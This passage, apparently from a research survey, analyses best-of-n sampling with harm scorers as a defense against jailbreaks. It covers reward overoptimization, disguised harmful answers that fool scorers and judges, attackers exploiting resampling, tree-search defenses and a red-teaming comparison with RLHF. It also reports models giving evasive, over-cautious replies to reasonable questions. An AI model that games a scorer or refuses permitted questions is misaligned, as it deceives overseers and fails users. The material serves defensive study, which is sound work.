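| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The difference is clear only for the weakest scorer, which made ordinary best-of-n worse than no selection. With the two strongest scorers, best-of-n was at least as good, even at this very large n. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-n is favored on tasks with right and wrong answers, where their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal. The adaptation by Wachi and colleagues improved results on harm when Beaver was the helpfulness scorer, but not when Skywork was.

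### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the pessimistic algorithm is too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their method, called caution, lowers the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks:

cautious score = r − λ × (prediction error)²

The error comes from a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers that one of its middle layers computes for a text. The researchers train this network on ordinary answers from the base model, so it predicts the features of similar answers well and those of unfamiliar answers badly. The training requires prompts but no human labels. The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique in which an agent earns a bonus for visiting states it cannot predict.

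Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the base model and OASST as the scorer, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table lists the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Test | Scorer alone | Scorer with caution | Unfamiliarity penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
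| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy with 512 candidates by 9.6 percentage points, a relative gain of 13%. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 15.5% because they compare caution's best result at any n with the plain scorer's result at 512. Caution also prevented most of the decline in accuracy, although accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak.

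The combined score did less well on the two harder tests, where the researchers got better results by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer. Caution can reduce the influence of a misleading scorer without making its scores any more informative.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognizing the expected format, which is useful on a mathematics test, but safe answers to dangerous questions have no standard format.

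Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they could also predict unfamiliar answers. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network worked much worse, reaching at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates.

Yu and colleagues expect caution to work for safety, but they tested it only on reasoning. The method assumes that familiar answers are better, whereas the typical answer to a hostile prompt with a base harm rate of 0.99 is harmful. A predictor trained on answers to such prompts could treat the rare refusal as unfamiliar. A predictor trained on ordinary conversations might do better, since it could flag the odd answer formats that many jailbreaks require. However, it might also penalize a careful reply to an unusual but legitimate question.

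### Staying close to what the base model usually writes

Regularized best-of-n, which Jinnai and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a bonus for answers that resemble the base model's usual output. Wang and colleagues describe two versions. The main one uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. The simpler version adds a multiple of the base model's log-probability for the answer:

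regularized score = r + weight × log π(y)

Yu and colleagues object that the computation required by the distance version grows with the square of n. It compares 120 pairs for 16 candidates and about 131,000 for 512, so this growth is a problem mainly for systems that draw hundreds of candidates.

Both versions favor typical answers, which works against a harm filter when most candidates are harmful. The log-probability version also tends to favor short texts, because each extra token usually makes the whole text less probable. A ten-word refusal would normally get a larger bonus than a careful explanation, which adds to harm scorers' existing bias toward refusals.

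### When win rate is the goal

Sriraman and Block challenge the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. They judge methods by win rate, the chance that people would prefer the selected answer to a fresh one from the base model, and measure the scorer's error by the pairs of answers it misranks. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

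The two theories give different results because rare, serious errors affect their measures differently. Huang and colleagues prove their result with cases in which the scorer is badly wrong about a few unlikely answers. Such answers can greatly reduce the average true score but hardly affect the win rate, which records only which of two answers is better. Suppose selection makes 99 answers out of 100 better by one point and the hundredth worse by 1,000 points. The win rate is 99%, but the average score falls by about nine points.

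Sriraman and Block have good reasons for choosing win rate. People usually supply comparisons rather than numerical scores, so the size of a "true score" may have little meaning. Multiplying every score by ten would also make the squared error a hundred times as large without changing the selected answer. Win rate is a sensible goal for chatbots in general, but a safety system exists to prevent rare disasters, so average harm is usually the better measure when some harms are much worse than others.

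The disagreement disappears if every answer is either harmful or harmless, because average score and win rate then measure the same thing. In that case, well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal under both theories. Here, "close to optimal" means that no other selection rule has a much better worst case with the same scorer, but the remaining harm may still be unacceptable.

Sriraman and Block also agree that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. They propose drawing N candidates and picking one at random from the highest-scoring N/M. With M set to 16, a system that draws 160 candidates would pick from the top ten. No answer can then become much more than 16 times as likely as under the base model, however many candidates the system draws. The extra draws improve the win rate modestly, from 94% for best-of-16 to about 97%, as measured by the scorer's own scores.

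They prove that in some cases this rule achieves a much better win rate than the algorithm of Huang and colleagues. It is also simpler, since it needs only a ranking. But if the scorer's top sixteenth is full of disguised harmful answers, choosing among them at random gives no protection.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble combines the scores of several models. It can average them, subtract a penalty when the models disagree, or take the lowest safety score. The last rule is the strictest, because a harmful answer then gets a high score only if every model overrates it. If three filters each miss 5% of harmful answers independently, all three miss the same answer about once in 8,000. If they share all their errors, the combined miss rate is still 5%. The strict rule also rejects more harmless answers. Three independent filters that each reject 10% of harmless answers would together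 reject 27%.

Two papers in 2023 studied the use of ensembles against overoptimization. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help mitigate it. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Wang and colleagues show mathematically why shared errors limit the benefit. In their example, each question has one right and one wrong answer, and m equally good scorers vote with equal weight. If every pair of scorers has correlation η, the chance of choosing the right answer is

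Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the spread of each scorer's evidence when its average is one point in favor of the right answer. With σ at 1, the formula gives:

| Scorers | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 90.2% | 85.1% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
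| Unlimited | 100% | 92.1% | 85.4% |

At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of scorers adds barely one percentage point. The errors of harm scorers can overlap heavily, as those of Jev and Llama Guard 3 did in tests by Lee and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues combined a text classifier and an activation probe, and the errors of these two overlapped less. One scorer that uses a different method may therefore help a developer more than several guards trained on similar data.

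Wang and colleagues also propose setting the weights by starting with equal values and adjusting them step by step to raise the average true score of the selected answers on a calibration set. Their pool can include the base model, which contributes its log-probability for each answer. A weight can become negative if a scorer is usually wrong. That can help on mathematics, but in a safety system a mistaken negative weight would make the selector favor answers that a harm scorer rates as dangerous.

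*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* tested the pool on science questions with pictures, using an artificial scorer with adjustable accuracy, and on GSM8K with four language models. The paper's poster reports that the calibrated pool improved steadily with more samples and outperformed best-of-n with various reward models. These tasks have answer keys, so the results do not show how well the calibration works with uncertain harm labels.

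### Training on answers that fooled the scorer

Developers can also use selection to find a scorer's mistakes. They run best-of-n with a large n, have people check the winners, add the wrongly scored answers to the training data and retrain the scorer. This takes less checking than random sampling because selection concentrates errors among the winners. If the scorer greatly overrates one answer in 1,000, people would have to check about 1,000 random answers to find one such error, but only about two winners of best-of-1,000.

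Some of the best evidence for adversarial training comes from work on harm, where Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier became harder to fool after adversarial retraining. Training for HaloGuard 2.0 also drew partly on an earlier version's mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues applied adversarial training to general reward models in 2025.

Yu and colleagues point out that developers can collect typical good answers fairly easily but cannot list every way to exploit a scorer. Retraining corrects the errors that people have found, but the next round of selection favors answers that exploit the remaining ones. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors still succeeded after the retraining, but took longer. Retraining also cannot correct an error that the people checking the winners fail to recognize.

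### The labels that tuning needs

Operators usually choose λ, μ, β, M or the weights in a pool by comparing settings on answers with trusted labels. In mathematics, the answer key provides the labels. For harm, they need human reviewers or a judge model, and the judge model may make the same mistakes as the scorer.

Suppose 5% of a base model's answers are harmful. Most of these are obviously harmful, but one answer in 1,000 is disguised so well that the scorer ranks it above all other answers. The operator evaluates the system with a judge that catches all the obvious harm and a tenth of the disguised harm.

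| Candidates | True rate of harm | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

According to the judge's labels, selection has cut harm by four fifths, but actual harm has almost doubled. HedgeTune would select a large n from these labels, and calibrating a pool of scorers on them could give the most weight to a scorer that shares the judge's errors. The assumption about the judge is plausible, since in the study by Lee and colleagues, more capable models missed nearly all the harm that Jev had confidently passed. Human labels are better but still uncertain, because the labelers in that study often disagreed.

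Accurate labels on random answers can also miss harmful answers that the system would select. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1/64 of answers almost two thirds of the time, but only about 16 of 1,000 random answers fall in that group. If 1% of the group is harmful, the sample will probably include no harmful answers from it. Labeling the answers that the system selects is far more efficient, but finding no harm in 300 of them shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. The operator would have to repeat this for every setting and every important kind of prompt.

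Attackers can use prompts that the calibration set did not include. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know in practice where overoptimization begins, especially for a single prompt. An operator without good labels can still limit the risk by keeping n small, because best-of-n can never make a harmful response more than n times as likely as it is with a single sample, whatever errors the scorer makes.

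## What the defense costs to run

Best-of-n uses an amount of computation per answer that grows almost in proportion to n. The user's wait grows more slowly, because a system can generate many candidates at once.

### Adding up the computation

A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, the figure that Erdil uses in *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Best-of-n has three costs. The base model reads the prompt once and keeps the result for all the candidates. It then writes n answers, and the scorer reads the prompt again with each one. The total is

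operations = 2B(P + nA) + 2Sn(P + A)

Here B and S are the numbers of parameters in the base model and the scorer, and P and A are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and in each answer. Take a base model with 8 billion parameters, a 500-token prompt and 500-token answers. One unscored answer needs 16 trillion operations. Best-of-16 needs the following, in trillions:

| Step | 1-billion-parameter scorer | 8-billion-parameter scorer |
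|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt once | 8 | 8 |
| Write 16 answers | 128 | 128 |
| Score 16 answers | 32 | 256 |
| Total | 168 | 392 |
| Relative to one unscored answer | 10.5 times | 24.5 times |

With the larger scorer, checking the answers takes twice as much compute as writing them. A scorer that kept the processed prompt in memory, as the base model does, would reduce the two multiples to 9.6 and 17.

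Rereading the prompt adds more compute when the prompt is long. If the user pastes in a 10,000-token document, best-of-16 with the small scorer takes 3.7 times the compute of one unscored answer, and scoring uses more than half of that. Reusing the processed prompt would reduce the total to 1.9 times.

By the same formula, checking a single answer with the small scorer adds 12.5% to compute. The newest Constitutional Classifiers, an alternative to best-of-16, add less than 1%.

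Erdil cites a 2024 price of 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B. At that price, a service that answers ten million prompts a day would pay $1,000 a day to generate one 500-token answer per prompt and $16,000 to generate sixteen, not including scoring. Larger models cost far more per token, but sixteen answers still cost sixteen times as much as one.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula ignores attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. Erdil's simplest model also leaves it out, on the grounds that it is negligible for short texts. Attention becomes significant for long texts.

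The formula also counts only arithmetic, while a chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Erdil estimates the time to write one token as the larger of two quantities:

- bytes per parameter × parameters / memory speed
- 2 × parameters × b / arithmetic speed

Here b is the number of answers the chip is generating at once. Suppose the chip can read 3 trillion bytes and do 900 trillion operations per second, and the 8-billion-parameter model uses two bytes per parameter. Reading the parameters takes 5.3 milliseconds per token, regardless of b. The arithmetic takes 0.02 milliseconds for one answer and 0.28 for sixteen. The two times are equal at b = 300, so generating fifteen extra candidates on an otherwise idle chip adds almost no time.

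A busy provider has no such idle capacity because it fills each chip with requests from many users. Generating sixteen candidates for one user uses capacity that could have answered fifteen other people. The multiple of 10.5 is therefore a fair estimate for a large chat service but too high for a model that runs on one person's computer.

### How long the user waits

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, say that n hardly affects the waiting time, because the system can write and score the candidates in parallel. This holds only while all the candidates fit on the hardware. In their tests, one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 120 candidates. Writing 480 on that chip would take four rounds, and so four times as long as writing 120.

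Measured times also rise before memory runs out. *StarOR* (2026) reports end-to-end times for best-of-n on a task in which a model writes programs to solve optimization problems:

| Candidates | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,600 | 37 seconds |
| 8 | 36,100 | 63 seconds |
| 32 | 141,800 | 104 seconds |

Sixteen times as many candidates took 2.8 times as long. These times include running the programs, which a harm filter would not need to do.

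Drawing candidates one after another is usually slower still. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the same accuracy on mathematics problems up to 1.6 times faster with parallel answers than with a single longer one, although the longer one used fewer tokens. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) found a larger gap on competition problems, where 128 parallel attempts took about six minutes and a method that learns from earlier attempts took 18 to 20.

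Even with unlimited hardware, the system has to wait for the longest candidate. If answer lengths are spread evenly between 200 and 800 tokens, the average is 500, but the longest of sixteen averages 765. At 50 tokens per second, the wait is about 15 seconds instead of 10. An operator could stop waiting once most candidates had finished, but this would favor short answers, which are often refusals.

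Best-of-n also rules out streaming, whereas a filter can allow it by checking a single answer as the model writes it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that earlier open guard models judged only complete answers, and it introduces a version that scores each token. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that its token-by-token monitor adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token to an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 1.2 seconds over a 500-token answer.

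Scoring adds further delay after the candidates are generated, especially if the scorer writes out its reasoning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues in which free reasoning made a guard model take 170.7% longer. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the increase to 34.9%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a successor to the dual-hypothesis framework, which reasons in internal numbers instead of text, reached its verdicts 11 to 19 times faster than the version that writes its reasoning out. Such savings apply to each of the n candidates scored.

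### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out long reasoning before the answer. If the base model in the example writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, and the small scorer reads only the answers, best-of-16 takes 14.9 times the compute of one unscored answer, up from 10.5 times without the reasoning. Total compute rises about sevenfold, to 1,192 trillion operations.

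Memory becomes a problem too, because the system stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished candidate. Llama 3 8B needs about 130 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so sixteen 500-token answers take up about a gigabyte. With the reasoning included, they take up more than nine gigabytes, over half as much as the model's parameters.

Losing streaming matters less here, since the user would wait 80 seconds for the reasoning anyway. But reasoning can vary greatly in length, and the user has to wait for the slowest of the sixteen chains.

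Generating the reasoning once and sampling sixteen answers from it would reduce the compute to only 2.9 times that of one answer. But all sixteen answers would then depend on the same reasoning. If that reasoning ends in a decision to help with a dangerous request, most of the answers will probably be harmful, leaving few harmless ones to select.

### Stopping at the first acceptable answer

Most prompts need fewer than sixteen candidates if the system stops at the first acceptable answer. If the filter accepts a share s of answers, such a system makes 1/s draws on average with no limit, and (1 − (1 − s)^n)/s with a maximum of n draws. The table uses the small scorer, a maximum of 16 draws and the filter from the earlier examples, which misses 5% of harmful answers and rejects 10% of harmless ones.

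| Base harm rate | Share accepted | Average draws | Compute, relative to one unscored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 times |
| 0.20 | 73% | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 0.90 | 14% | 6.7 | 4.7 times |
| 0.99 | 5.9% | 10.6 | 7.1 times |

On ordinary prompts, this removes nearly all the extra compute of best-of-16. The most hostile prompts take the most compute, so an attacker could run up the operator's bill as well as get more chances to beat the filter. Setting a maximum of three draws addresses both problems. The last prompt then takes 2.3 times the compute of one answer, and the chance of releasing a harmful answer falls from 52% to 14%.

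Stopping early gives up the chance of finding an answer with a better harm score, but that may not matter. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) argues that an answer only has to pass a safety threshold, and that pushing the score higher could make answers overly cautious. The paper's test drew 20 answers per prompt, grouped them by Llama Guard 3 score and had GPT-4 judge how many in each group were safe. The argument assumes that the scorer makes few errors just above the threshold.

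If the system draws answers one at a time, each rejected answer adds about ten seconds to the user's wait. A prompt that needs three draws therefore takes twice as long as drawing sixteen candidates in parallel.

### Deciding when another draw is worth its cost

A threshold filter needs a cutoff that someone has chosen in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, calculate one from the cost of sampling. They treat each candidate as a closed box that costs c to open and contains an unknown score v. The best rule is to keep opening boxes until one contains a score of at least τ, where

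average of max(v − τ, 0) = c

At the threshold τ, the expected gain from another draw equals its cost. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.005, τ is 0.9 and the system needs ten draws on average. If each draw costs 0.02, τ falls to 0.8 and the average falls to five.

In deployment, the distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown. Kalayci and colleagues estimate it from the first few candidates, using the scores above the median to predict how high later scores might go. They bias the estimate upward so that sampling doesn't stop too soon.

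The method matched the quality of ordinary best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer candidates, and the reduction was largest at the strictest quality targets. The tests used 200 prompts, half of them from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, with four language models and two reward models.

The method of Kalayci and colleagues is better suited to improving general quality than to preventing harm. Because reward scores differ so much between prompts, it defines a good answer relative to the 99th percentile of scores for the same prompt. On a hostile prompt, an answer at that percentile may still be harmful. A safety system would have to add a fixed cutoff, and the number of draws would then depend mostly on that cutoff.

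### Giving some prompts more candidates than others

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a fixed budget of draws among several prompts. In its example, one prompt gets a good answer on 95% of draws and another on 5%. With 25 draws each, the expected number of prompts with a good answer is 1.72. Making ten draws for each and giving the remaining 30 to whichever prompt still lacks a good answer raises the expected number to 1.87.

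Their full method does the same with continuous scores. It spends three quarters of the budget drawing equally for each prompt, estimates how much each prompt would gain from more draws, and divides the rest accordingly. With five prompts and an average of 120 draws each, it did about as well as dividing a 20% larger budget equally. The results were similar on two datasets that include harmful requests. Raman and colleagues use only two rounds because each further round can't start until the previous one finishes.

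For a harm filter, this rule could assign the extra draws to the wrong prompts. The prompt with a 5% success rate looks like a hostile prompt, and resampling does the most damage on hostile prompts.

It would be safer to choose n from an estimate of the prompt's risk. *PGuard* (2026) describes a check on all traffic that uses little compute and, like Anthropic's probe, reads the base model's internal activations. An operator could use the same kind of signal to set n. If the system drew sixteen candidates for 1% of prompts and one for the rest, the average cost would rise by only about 10%. But a dangerous prompt that the check missed would get only one candidate, so there would be no selection.

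### Abandoning weak candidates early

The methods above reduce the number of candidates. Speculative rejection, from Sun and colleagues, reduces the number that the system finishes. It works as follows:

1. Start many more candidates than the chip could hold if all of them ran to full length.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the unfinished answers.
3. Stop the lowest-scoring share, for example half, and continue the rest.
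4. Repeat until the remaining answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Stopping low-scoring answers early relies on partial scores predicting final ones. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a user asks how to break into a bank account. An answer that opened with a firm refusal had a partial score of 2.92 and a final score of 8.19, while one that began to explain how had a partial score of −1.88 and a final score of −0.50. For a set of 1,000 answers, they calculate that an ideal cutoff partway through, which a real system can't know in advance, would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the best answer.

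With Llama-3-8B on general instructions, speculative rejection used one chip to reach a score that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 chips to reach in a similar time. GPT-4-Turbo also judged answers from each method against answers from best-of-120. Averaged over three models, it preferred speculative rejection 66% of the time and best-of-3,840 63% of the time. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned model, the one most like deployed chatbots, because its answers were shorter and left fewer chances to reject.

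The savings are also smaller at the values of n that most systems use. If best-of-16 in the worked example dropped half its candidates after 128 tokens, total compute would fall from 10.5 to 7.8 times that of one answer. Scoring the unfinished answers uses up part of the saving.

An early harm score can be wrong in either direction. An answer that refuses and then complies looks safest at the start, so it would be kept. A careful answer about cleaning products has to name the products that are dangerous to mix, and might be dropped before it reaches the first-aid advice. Sun and colleagues note that reward models normally train on complete answers and that an answer may continue in an unexpected way.

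Reducing the compute needed for sampling also makes overoptimization easier to reach. Most systems have kept n small because sampling more candidates takes a lot of compute, and this has incidentally limited overoptimization. A method that approximates sampling thousands of candidates on one chip removes that limit.

### Small batches with an acceptability threshold

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) proposes drawing answers in small batches and stopping when the best answer so far is good enough. This is faster than drawing one answer at a time and less wasteful than drawing them all at once.

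They also change the scorer so that it can identify answers that are good enough. Labelers may reject both answers in a pair instead of choosing the better one, and the scorer learns the log-odds that a person would choose an answer over no answer. A score of zero then separates acceptable from unacceptable answers, much as in the cost model of Dai and colleagues.

If speed matters most, the system stops at any score above zero. If reliability matters most, the threshold rises with the number of draws N:

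F(threshold)^N = F(0)

Suppose 95% of answers to difficult prompts score below zero. For 16 draws, the threshold is then the 99.7th percentile of their scores. The best of 16 answers exceeds it 5% of the time, the same chance that a single answer has of scoring above zero. Using this higher threshold largely removes the added risk of ordinary resampling.

| Method, with up to 32 candidates | Unacceptable answers approved | Share of acceptable answers approved |
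|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 with a cutoff of zero | 210 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, stopping above zero | 225 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 65.7% |

The fast version cut the average time by 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but approved slightly more unacceptable answers. The strict version approved 70% fewer unacceptable answers but also rejected about a third of the acceptable ones, which would frustrate a product's users.

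The baseline also shows the danger of a larger n. The system approved 104 unacceptable answers with one candidate and about twice as many with 32, even though average quality was higher with 32.

These figures come from a very small test in which a model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews. A text counted as "acceptable" if its sentiment was positive, and a classifier simulated the human labelers. The rising threshold could also work for harm, but only if the difficult prompts used to set it resemble the ones attackers send.

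### SAFFRON-1 and the cost of searching

Tree search also uses extra compute, but it steers an answer while the model writes it. It extends several partial answers step by step, scores the possible continuations and keeps the most promising. This works well in mathematics, and *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also makes models safer, using Llama 3 8B as the base model and Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer. The attack in that test interferes with how the model's answer begins, so that the model tends to continue with a harmful answer.

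Tree search did worse than best-of-n for the same amount of compute. With about 90 trillion operations, best-of-n lowered the attack success rate to around 0.5, beam search (which keeps a fixed number of partial answers) to about 0.7, and Monte Carlo tree search to about 0.8.

Most of the difference came from the scorer, which best-of-n calls once per finished candidate and tree search calls for every continuation it considers. Doubling the number of continuations in beam search from two to four lowered the success rate from 0.781 to 0.562 but raised compute from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Tree search in mathematics can also check whether several attempts reach the same result, which isn't possible with open-ended answers.

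SAFFRON-1 reduces the number of scorer calls by using a scorer that rates every possible next token in one call. If the search holds four partial answers and considers four next tokens for each, an ordinary scorer needs 16 calls per step and this one needs four.

To train the scorer, Qiu and colleagues used Llama Guard to score four million partial texts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. They then trained a modified copy of Llama Guard to predict each score one token ahead. Its predictions were mostly within one point of Llama Guard's scores, on a scale from −10 to 10. The search covers only tokens that are likely under the base model, and it excludes any token that never appeared in the training data, because the scorer's ratings of those are arbitrary. It also stores openings shared by several texts only once.

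The researchers gave every method about as much compute as best-of-32 uses. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-n | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to lower the attack success rate to about 0.4, while best-of-n needed about 190 trillion. Widening the search to 64 partial answers lowered the rate on Harmful HEx-PHI further, to 0.336.

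The best-of-n result is one of the few direct measurements of this defense against an attack. If every prompt had a base harm rate of 0.897, a perfect scorer with 32 candidates would leave an attack success rate of 3%, but the measured rate was 58%. Some prompts probably produced harmful answers on nearly every draw, and Llama Guard must also have misjudged some candidates, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

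All answers were limited to 32 tokens, about two sentences. That is long enough to see whether a model refuses at first, but not whether it later complies, so the success rates for full answers could be quite different. Short answers also make a search that scores every token appear to need less compute. The paper's evidence that SAFFRON-1 preserves quality consists of selected replies to harmful prompts, so the method's effect on ordinary users is unknown.

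SAFFRON-1 also lacks best-of-n's limit on how much more likely an answer can become than it is under the base model. A search that uses the scorer to choose every token can produce an answer that the base model would almost never write, so a flaw in the scorer could do much more damage.

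## How it compares with training the model to be safe

Safety training changes the base model's weights so that it writes harmful answers less often. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to write answers that a learned scorer rates highly. Best-of-n uses the same kind of scorer, but on every query instead of during training.

### The 2022 red-teaming experiment

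Ganguli and colleagues made an early and unusually large comparison. They paid 324 crowdworkers to get harmful answers out of a chatbot and collected 38,961 attempts. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. The workers did not know which of four systems they were attacking:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior
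- best-of-16, in which the prompted model wrote 16 answers and a preference model chose the two least harmful to show
- an RLHF model, which started as the prompted model and learned to maximize the same preference model's score

Each system came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Best-of-16 and RLHF started from the same model and used the same scorer, so the comparison between them has few confounding factors.

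Best-of-16 was the hardest system to attack at every model size. The 14 examples made little difference. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the 52-billion-parameter RLHF model matched best-of-16 on harmlessness score.

That score should be interpreted cautiously because it came from the same kind of preference model that chose the answers for best-of-16 and supplied the reward for RLHF. Both methods had optimized for it, so it could miss any harm that the preference model failed to detect. The attackers' ratings of their own success, which did not depend on the preference model, also showed that best-of-16 was especially hard to attack, but they showed no clear trend with model size. The evidence that selection works is therefore stronger than the evidence that RLHF came to match it.

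The human ratings were noisy too. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and their ratings agreed only modestly with each other's and the attackers'. Agreement among all four raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Neither measure shows how useful the answers were. Ganguli and colleagues believe that best-of-16 may have done so well because it tended to be evasive, even though they had trained the preference model on helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Evasive replies thwart attackers but also leave ordinary users' reasonable questions unanswered.

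### Training can produce evasive answers too

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues describe the same problem in safety-trained models. Some early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for example by telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure.

The researchers blame how they collected labels. Workers attacking the model had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the scorer learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. The researchers would have preferred a model that explained its objection and perhaps talked the user out of the plan. They partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training. Best-of-n sampling with the same scorer would have the same bias, and sampling more candidates would make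 it worse.

Bai and colleagues also compared the two methods on helpfulness, and their best RLHF models did about as well as best-of-64 or better. The researchers call this comparison rough because the systems used different data and settings. Best-of-n sampling also made the workers wait, so the researchers raised their pay.

### What training can change

Selection can only choose among answers the base model already writes, whereas training can make rare safe answers common. Suppose a prompt has a base harm rate of 99%. Best-of-4 with a perfect scorer still releases a harmful answer 96% of the time. If training alone lowers the harm rate to 50%, adding best-of-4 reduces it to 6%.

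Training can also move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion candidates to reach even 20 nats. But a larger divergence is not an advantage in itself, and Gao and colleagues found neither method clearly better at avoiding overoptimization.

Safe RLHF, a method from Dai and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence of how much training can reduce harm. They started with Alpaca-7B, an open model with no safety training, and ran three rounds. In each round, they collected new labels, trained a reward model and a cost model on them, and then trained the language model to raise reward while keeping average cost under a limit. From the second round on, the prompts included successful attacks. The weight on cost rose when the model exceeded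 the limit and fell otherwise. This gave a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than any of the seven fixed weights they tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 100.

People labeled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. Ratings from human comparisons imply that people would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

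Selecting from six Alpaca answers could match that harm rate if the scorer were perfect and Alpaca were equally likely to answer each prompt harmfully. But the cost model in the last round classified only 86% of answers correctly. If it made errors equally often on harmful and harmless answers, about 16% of the Alpaca answers accepted by a threshold filter using it would be harmful. Ranking answers by their cost scores might do better.

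Training may have done so well partly because random scoring errors tend to average out over many examples, while a single error by a filter can release a harmful answer. Each new round also gave the researchers a chance to correct the previous scorer's mistakes. Training cannot average out the scorer's consistent errors.

Training a model to be safe can affect abilities unrelated to safety. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better on tests without worked examples and about the same on tests with them. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's abilities unchanged, although a badly chosen scorer can still reject its best answers.

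Selection is easier to update than safety training. *Safety Context Injection* (2026), which proposes checking each query before the model answers, notes that retraining is expensive and may not keep up with new jailbreaks.

However, anyone who runs an open model can leave out the selection step, while safety training stays in the weights they download. Further training can still undo that protection. Dai and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the objective and use their published safety data to make a model more harmful.

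### When training costs less

Training takes a large amount of compute once, while selection adds some to every query. If training takes T operations and selection adds E operations per query, the two cost the same after

break-even number of queries = T / E

Take the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter base model, a 1-billion-parameter scorer, and prompts and answers of 500 tokens each. Learning from a token takes about six operations per parameter, three times as many as reading it. For each training prompt, reinforcement learning then needs roughly the following, in trillions of operations:

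| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Write one answer | 16 |
| Score it | 2 |
| Read it with the original model, to measure the change | 16 |
| Learn from it in four passes | 192 |
| Total | 226 |

Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their labeled data and 369,000 written by a model. With that many prompts, T is about 1.1 × 10^20 operations. The break-even point depends heavily on the kind of selection. The last column assumes ten million queries a day.

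| Defense | Extra operations per query | Break-even queries | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on every prompt | 152 trillion | 750,000 | 1.8 hours |
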